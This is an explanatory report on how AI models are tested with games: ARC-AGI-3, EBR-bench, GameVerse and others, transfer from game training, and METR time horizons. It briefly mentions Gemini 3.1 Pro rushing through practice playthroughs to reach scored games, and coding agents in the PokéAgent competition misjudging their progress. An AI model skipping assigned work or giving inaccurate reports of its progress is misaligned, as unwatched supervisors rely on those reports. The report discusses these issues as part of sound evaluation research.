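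In one of these games, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The model could apparently infer the rules but could not build on them when the harness discarded its conclusions. OpenAI chose this example and benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize found the same pattern in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. Han and colleagues later got GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.0% on the public games with their visual harness, so even 38.3% was well below what the model could do with enough help.

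GPT-6 Astra kept track of a game in its notes, using a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps still to come. One plan listed three steps in order, each of which set the length of one of two mechanisms. When ARC Prize also let the model run code, in the harness from *PRO-LONG*, it wrote a route-finder for the maze game, added programs for combat and patrols as those appeared, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. A wrong prediction then revealed a rule it had misunderstood.

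At maximum effort with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs no more actions than people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

Not all models can learn an unfamiliar game yet. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, and Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 2.55%. These models may have run without an adapter, so the harness could explain part of their gap with the leading models. The leading models' scores are now too close to 100% to rank them. The games are also small and predictable. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal.

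Improving within a run can also matter in a game that the model knows well. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives a model one hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft, and lets it test the program in practice games. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents available. Practice may not have caused the higher scores, because a better model might both practise more and write better code. Even the best programs, written by GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against the top three programs written by people.

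### EBR-bench: practising the same game

Earthborne Rangers is a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, mostly by playing cards. Epoch AI chose it for EBR-bench because few people have written about it and it requires little spatial reasoning. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a text version of the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours. The agent can read the rulebook, look up cards and keep notes, but it must discover the 21 scored objectives itself.

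In EBR-bench, the agent has the rules from the start, so the benchmark depends less on inferring rules than ARC-AGI-3 does. It mainly tests whether an agent improves across playthroughs. The agent knows that only its last few playthroughs count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment.

Epoch AI published the first results in July 2026, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played up to 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives an expert completes. The scores were not bad for a beginner, as Epoch AI guessed that a new human player would complete between zero and eight objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

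The models' main tactical weakness was fatigue, which works like damage by removing cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. If a player with a 24-card deck uses one card a round and loses another *f* to fatigue, the day lasts 24/(1 + *f*) rounds, which fits the figures below.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
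| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The expert gets almost twice as many rounds as the models to pursue objectives. An expert first deals with dangerous creatures and obstacles, using few resources, while the models often went straight for an objective and took avoidable fatigue. They didn't improve at this with practice, although they had many chances in each game to notice that dealing with dangers first reduces fatigue.

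The models also experimented very little with the decks that players build before each game. Epoch AI groups the possible decks into 32 broad types and estimates that the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst, so it would be sensible to try many of them in practice games. Yet each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wasted some of its practice, ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as possible to reach the games that counted.

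Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. Their scores rose by 2 to 3.5 objectives but remained well below the expert's. This is useful evidence about contamination because it suggests that good written advice helped these models but could not make them play well. The size of the effect depends on the advice, however, since a later Epoch AI guide with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions helped more.

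### Later results on EBR-bench

In September, GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a profile of one of the benchmark's researchers, it got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which let the player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without identifying how strong it was.

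Epoch AI banned the card so that the benchmark would test more than a single trick. The ban makes the scores a better measure of careful play, but it also means that a real discovery no longer counts. The best human player in Epoch AI's study had found the same trick, and looking for unexpectedly strong options is a large part of learning a card game.

A high score does not by itself show learning, since a model might have played that well the first time. Epoch AI therefore compares runs in which the agent plays eight practice games before two scored games with runs in which it plays only the two scored games. A run's score is the better of its two scored games, and the learning score is the score with practice minus the score without it. An agent that completes eight objectives without practice and 13 with it has a learning score of five.

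| Models | Change with practice |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (July 2026) | None over 30 playthroughs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, in one experimental setting |
| Other frontier models (October 2026) | 2 to 3 more objectives |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | Substantial improvement over ten playthroughs |

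The last row comes from Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, which calls these models the first to improve substantially over ten games. This is hard to reconcile with the five objectives that Opus 5.5 gained, unless Ou uses a different setting or measures improvement differently. Either way, the best models' results were flat in July and no longer are.

Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience for the human baseline, paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, and had them play using nearly the same text interface as the models. Thirteen of them finished. They earned a bonus for completing at least ten objectives, which Epoch AI described at the time as "better than AI". The best player completed all 21.

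Comparing how much people and models learned is difficult because nobody can make a person forget the game and start again without practice. Epoch AI instead subtracts people's best score in their first two games from their best in the two that counted. People knew that the first games did not count, so some may have explored at the expense of their score. Someone who could have completed six objectives but completed only four because they were exploring would seem to have learned two objectives more than they did. Epoch AI found no sign that people took their early games less seriously, but any such effect would make the models look further behind people at learning than they are.

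Generality Labs audited EBR-bench and argued that it might understate what models can learn. It found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions uncorrected, and it suggested making agents tidy their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability being tested.

Memory settings alone can change the result by as much as practice does. Most of the models Epoch AI compared did better or about as well when the harness summarised their history at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the context window. GPT-5.5 gained 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, but Claude Fable 5 lost 11.9 points. A model that seems unable to learn may therefore be losing what it learned when the harness summarises its history.

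### GameVerse: learning from video

*GameVerse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from 2024 and 2025 could learn a game as people often do, by watching a better player. It used 15 games, from tic-tac-toe to Red Dead Redemption 2. After a failed attempt, the model watched a recording of its own play and an expert's video from the internet. It wrote down what it had done wrong, and the harness added these lessons to its instructions for the next attempt.

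The table shows scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for people who were new to the games. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average rank and played from screenshots using the mouse and keyboard.

| Game | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before | Gemini 2.5 Pro, after | New human players, before | New human players, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 24 | 68 | 93 | 100 |
| 2048 | 13 | 26 | 16 | 47 |
| Angry Birds | 33 | 42 | 46 | 74 |
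| Slay the Spire | 4 | 8 | 34 | 81 |
| Civilization VI | 0 | 0 | 54 | 96 |
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | 10 | 10 | 58 | 83 |
| Average of all 15 games | 30 | 37 | 69 | 89 |

People gained about 20 points on average, while the model gained 6.5, nearly half of which came from Snake. In the longest games, people improved greatly, but the videos made almost no difference to the model. The human gain also includes ordinary practice, since people remember their first attempt with or without a video, whereas the model keeps only its written lessons.

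Part of the difficulty was carrying out a good plan. Four of the models also played four of the games with named actions, such as choosing a position on the board, instead of raw mouse and keyboard controls. The videos raised their scores by about 8.7 points on average with named actions and by 3.75 with the raw controls, so the models had evidently learned something that they couldn't put into practice with a mouse and keyboard.

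The researchers also separated the two kinds of video for two models, using named actions in tic-tac-toe, Angry Birds and Plants vs. Zombies.

| Material for the lessons | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 61.0 |
| Own failures only | 50.8 | 72.0 |
| Expert video only | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Both | 65.5 | 76.7 |
| Lessons written by the other model | 59.1 | 72.6 |

The weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, gained most from watching an expert, while Qwen gained most from studying its own mistakes. Each model did best with lessons it had written itself, so poor lessons don't fully explain GPT-4o-mini's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that applying a lesson is harder than extracting it. But with only three games and five to ten attempts at each, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

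*GameVerse* tests whether a model can apply a demonstration, since an expert video shows the model much of the solution. This skill is useful but easier than discovering a strategy alone. The games are also popular, so the benchmark does not separate learning from recall of what the model already knows about them.

### How people and models differ over repeated play

*Learn2Play Bench* has people and agents repeatedly play games with unknown rules. Between 21 and 30 people played each game, and overall their best scores were higher than the agents' best scores. People also varied their play more. In games that stayed the same each time, the similarity between the actions in one attempt and those in the next averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, people set a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for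 agents.

This fits the narrow choice of decks in EBR-bench. An agent that has found a reliable strategy tends to repeat it, even if a better one exists. This consistency can also help, and agents did better than people in games that required precise calculation or a long sequence of correct actions. However, the comparison favours people because it uses the three best human players in each game.

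*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) examines how players choose their moves as well as whether they win. According to *Guo ら*, a Japanese summary of the study (Fukai, 2026), 32 students played 709 games of three competitive types. Over about ten games, most of them shifted from seeking the largest immediate gain to planning ahead. On the measures chosen for each game, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 players improved. Four kinds of agent designed to improve through play made only brief gains. They reflected on their games but had trouble turning those reflections into lasting changes in how they played.

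Groups of models had a similar problem. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups played a coordination game ten times without being able to see their partners. Human groups reliably improved, while groups of language models stayed at about the same level or got worse. This April study and the August study on students both predate Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2, so their findings may not apply to the models that now improve with practice on EBR-bench.

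## Does success in games predict competence elsewhere?

Game results could predict competence elsewhere in three ways. Models that do well in games may tend to do well on other tests. Games may expose weaknesses that other tests miss and that also cause trouble when models do real work. Training on games may also make a model better at other tasks. Any one of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

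### Do game scores go together with other scores?

Hu and colleagues compared how eight models ranked in the games of *lmgame-Bench* and on 20 established benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming, physics, language, visual reasoning, puzzles and factual knowledge. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula for eight models is

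ρ = 1 − Σ*d*²/84.

Hu and colleagues found that models' scores in Sokoban correlated strongly with their scores on mathematics and programming tests. Candy Crush scores correlated strongly with programming scores, and Tetris and 2048 scores with puzzle scores. Ace Attorney scores correlated with those on a language test. They left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied so much between runs.

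Eight models are very few for such a study. If two tests rank the models identically and one model then drops from first to last on one of them, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.33. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.96. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks also produces 100 correlations, so a few would look strong by chance.

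The choice of models is a bigger problem. Five of the eight reasoned at length before answering, and with the harness on, only those five solved anything in Sokoban. Long reasoning also helps with mathematics. If two tests ranked the five reasoning models above the other three but ordered the models within each group at random, the two rankings would still have an average correlation of 0.71. Much of the link between Sokoban and mathematics could therefore come from whether a model reasons at length.

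Hu and colleagues also tried to predict how models would rank in each game from their ranks in five areas. The predictions correlated with the real rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. A good fit is easy to get because each formula had six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models. The weights can't show which skills a game requires, because they depend heavily on which areas are included. Mathematics had a weight of 1.98 in the formula for Tetris, but it fell to 0.005 when the researchers replaced language and physics with general knowledge and puzzles.

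Even a much larger study would find that most benchmarks correlate, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Reading ability and shoe size correlate among schoolchildren for a similar reason, since both increase with age. To remove such an effect, a researcher can calculate the correlation that remains between two scores, *x* and *y*, after allowing for a third measure, *z*:

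(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)).

If game scores and work scores correlate at 0.64, and each correlates at 0.8 with general ability, then the partial correlation between game and work scores, controlling for general ability, is zero, because its numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. An employer who already had an agent's general benchmark score would learn nothing more about its work from its game score.

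### Different strengths in different domains

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, counting different reasoning settings separately, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations that agents face. The questions came from 23 existing datasets and covered five domains, with 200 questions in each. The models looked at pictures or recordings and answered questions about the situation or the next action, but did not play the games.

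| Model | Games | Websites and apps | First-person video | Spatial planning | Robotics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | **70.0%** | 40.5% | 67.0% | **62.5%** | **52.5%** | **58.5%** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0% | 34.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 62.5% | **47.0%** | 69.0% | 51.0% | 45.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 61.0% | 43.0% | **72.5%** | 55.0% | 43.5% | 55.0% |
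| Kimi K3 | 63.5% | 22.0% | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.0% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.5% | 35.5% | 60.0% | 41.0% | 33.0% | 44.0% |

Three models each lead at least one domain, but some of the leads are small, and with 200 questions per domain, each score has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. Larger reversals are better evidence that rankings differ between domains. Kimi K3 came third of 22 in games but sixteenth on websites and apps, where most of the questions depend on finding the right button or link.

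The full results also show how much general progress contributes to a correlation. The rank correlation between games and websites is 0.71 across all 22 entries, but only 0.20 among the 11 with the highest overall averages. Correlations usually shrink when the models are more alike, and 11 entries leave a wide margin of error, so the true figure could be much higher. Still, someone choosing between leading models for office work would learn little from these game scores.

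A test close to the intended task can be a much better guide. Across 12 models, the spatial-planning questions in *AgentVQA* had a rank correlation of 0.895 with *SpatialWorld*, a benchmark in which agents act inside simulations. *AgentVQA*'s other four domains correlated less strongly with *SpatialWorld*. *AgentVQA* as a whole agreed only moderately with general tests, with correlations of 0.67 for a test of visual reasoning across academic subjects and 0.59 for one of graduate-level science.

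Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort its own wrong answers by cause. In games, 71% of the errors analysed came from misreading the picture, and few came from misunderstanding the rules. On websites and apps, 78% came from failing to locate the right part of the screen. People checked only 100 of Gemini's decisions, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that some failures in games resemble failures in office work. For example, an agent that misjudges where a door is in a game may also miss a button it tries to click.

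Games are most useful as tests when they reveal a weakness that short questions cannot. In Epoch AI's board game, for example, the models of July 2026 did not improve over 30 playthroughs, which no single-question test could have shown.

### Does training on games improve other skills?

A training experiment avoids the problem of general progress because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on very simple versions of two games. One copy played Sokoban with one box on a 6×6 board, and another played Tetris with two kinds of block on a 4×4 board. Each copy received a reward for success and a small penalty for each action, so shorter solutions scored higher.

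They then tested the models on other tasks. In Blocksworld, the player rearranges three stacked blocks into a target arrangement, which the researchers described in sentences, as a list or as a grid. In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description. The next table shows success rates before and after Sokoban training. The model had to write out its reasoning in half of the tests and answered directly in the rest. Each trained model used the same format in training as in the test.

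| Test | With reasoning, before | With reasoning, after | Direct answer, before | Direct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same board size | 11.3% | 24.2% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 12.9% |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0% | 17.6% | 1.6% | 34.4% |
| Blocksworld in sentences | 64.7% | 64.1% | 34.0% | 44.9% |
| Blocksworld as a list | 17.9% | 32.7% | 17.3% | 23.1% |
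| Blocksworld as a grid | 9.0% | 29.5% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| WebShop | 7.0% | 19.1% | 37.9% | 43.8% |

On WebShop, success rose from 7.0% to 19.1% after training when the model had to write out its reasoning. The untrained model succeeded 37.9% of the time when it answered directly, so writing out its reasoning had evidently hurt it badly, and the training may mostly have repaired some of that damage. With direct answers, the gain was 5.9 points on 256 tasks, which could easily be chance.

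Blocksworld presented as a grid gives better evidence of transfer. The trained model's 29.5% is more than twice the untrained model's score in either format, so learning a format cannot explain the gain. Hu and colleagues make the same argument. However, moving blocks on a grid is a lot like pushing a box on one, so the result only shows transfer to a similar task.

Training on games did not improve scores in mathematics or database queries. On school mathematics problems, the score went from 89.5% to 89.0%, although a model that already solves nine problems in ten has little room to improve. On a test of turning questions into database queries, the score fell from 25.0% to 17.5% after Sokoban training and to 19.8% after Tetris training. The drop after Sokoban training is about twice its standard error, so the training may have done real harm. In another experiment, a model trained on half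 Sokoban tasks and half mathematics tasks ended slightly behind one trained only on mathematics.

The study's 2025 abstract highlighted the transfer to planning tasks. The 2026 abstract by Hu and colleagues keeps the claim about correlations but does not mention transfer.

Other researchers report that training on games improves models' performance in mathematics. Hu and colleagues cite *SPIRAL*, which trained models on competitive games, and *Play to Generalize*, which tested a vision-language model on visual mathematics and geometry. They object that *SPIRAL*'s baseline scores for one comparison model are far below those published by that model's developer. A baseline that is too low makes any improvement over it look larger than it is.

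*Orak* instead recorded strong models such as GPT-4o playing all 12 of its games and trained smaller models to imitate them. The recordings included the actions and the steps that led to them, such as criticism of the previous move. *Orak* reports that the smaller models improved in new situations within the same games, in games outside the training data, and in mathematics and web tasks.

This transfer reached further than the gains from Sokoban, but the games may not be the cause. The small models were copying the reasoning of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, which could have helped them whatever the subject. Researchers could test this by training other copies of the small models on an equal amount of GPT-4o's work on tasks other than games. If those copies improved as much in mathematics, the games would have had no special benefit. Intensive game training can also make a model worse at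 other tasks, as it did with SIMA 2.

### Long coding jobs and children's games

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The researchers then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time that the people took. A common form of such a curve is

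*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *t* is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Measured by time horizon, models could do hours of skilled work while still failing at children's games. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours, but the same model spent more than 50,000 steps in one office building in Pokémon Red. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) but was stuck for months in the game's last cave.

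Part of the explanation is that human time measures difficulty for people, and a task that is easy for people may be hard for a model. METR expects time horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

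Programming also suits language models better than Game Boy games do. Code is text, and a failed program often returns an error message that identifies the faulty line. In Pokémon, a character who walks into a wall stays where it is, and the model has to detect that the picture hasn't changed. The files in a programming project keep an exact record of the work, while an agent in a game may depend on notes that are incomplete or false. Developers can also train models on huge numbers of programming tasks that a computer checks, and they have a strong commercial reason to do so.

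Coding agents can also take shortcuts that aren't available in a role-playing game, where the agent has to walk every step of the route. METR notes that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they can write in one go what a person would write in many attempts.

A long game is not always a long task in METR's sense. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because each can be solved independently. Pokémon falls between one long task and many short ones. Most of its battles require little knowledge of earlier ones, but the errands and cave puzzles have to be done in order, and an agent that loses a note can be delayed by days.

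The gap has narrowed a great deal in 2026, mainly because models have improved at games. Fable 5 finished FireRed from raw screenshots, and GPT-6 Astra wins almost all its runs of Slay the Spire at the easiest level. Software horizons have grown too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's at about a working week, but the model still loses most of its Slay the Spire runs at the hardest level.

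The exact size of the gap is hard to state because long software horizons are uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human task times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate was much more stable.

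### The dispute over generalisation

Sceptics argue that games leave out much of what makes work difficult. A game has fixed rules and a set definition of success, and a player who loses a battle can usually try again. At work, a client can change their mind halfway through a project, a worker who sends confidential files to the wrong person can't take them back, and what counts as success is often the hardest thing to decide.

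METR's recent tests support this last point. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

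Even benchmarks that resemble real work more closely than games do may overstate what models can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that tests with automatic scoring favour tidy tasks. Naam used general benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time. These estimates were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data on its internal work, and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Impossible tasks in the companies' data could account for part of the difference, an objection Naam discusses. If results on coding tests can differ this much from results in coding work, game results are presumably an even worse guide to real work.

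A model can learn an unfamiliar game quickly and still fall short at professional work. Claude Fable 5.2 did very well on ARC-AGI-3 and improved with practice on Epoch AI's board game. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

Supporters can reply that the sceptics' description fits some games better than others. A careless action in NetHack or Slay the Spire can erase hours of progress, ARC-AGI-3 players have to discover the rules, and Minecraft leaves most goals to the player. Coding tests share many of the limits sceptics see in games, including clear goals and retries, but people still find them useful.

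Simple conditions also make failures easier to interpret. If an agent walks around the same building for four days with a clear goal and unlimited retries, vague instructions or a difficult client can't explain the failure. Whether the failure suggests problems elsewhere depends on its cause. A model that fails at Super Mario because it misjudges jumps may still be good at bookkeeping, but one that writes a false note and relies on it for 1,800 steps could do the same in a long software project. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case against treating a high game score as proof of general competence than against using games to find faults in memory, planning and recovery.

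### How long can an agent work alone?

A time horizon does not answer this question. METR stresses that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act on its own. It also usually refers to a 50% success rate, which is too low for most unsupervised work. If β in the formula above is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 3-hour tasks and 95% of 38-minute tasks. METR does not report horizons at 99% because they would require many more tasks and would be very sensitive to a few faulty ones.

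Averages can also hide which tasks are safe to delegate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The model can therefore be much more or less reliable on a particular task than the average suggests, so it helps an employer to know which group the task belongs to.

Long games also let researchers measure how often an agent gets stuck after thousands of steps, how soon it notices, and whether its notes are still accurate. Researchers can compare the agent's reports with the true state of the game, which the emulator stores. This comparison matters because a supervisor who isn't watching relies on those reports, and the programming agents in the PokéAgent competition often misjudged their progress.

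Suppose an agent gets stuck without noticing once every 20 hours on average, at random times. Its chance of working an eight-hour shift without getting stuck is e^(−8/20), or about 67%. If it stays stuck until a person looks, each failure loses about one hour of work when the person checks every two hours, and about 12 hours when they check once a day. An agent that gets stuck just as often but notices within ten minutes could safely go much longer between checks.

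The rate measured in a game doesn't carry over directly to another job, where the agent may get stuck more or less often and mistakes may do more harm. A company could test whether the agents that notice their mistakes soonest in games also do so in its own work. It would run several agents, all with the same harness, in long games and on copies of its past projects, then compare the results after allowing for differences in general ability.
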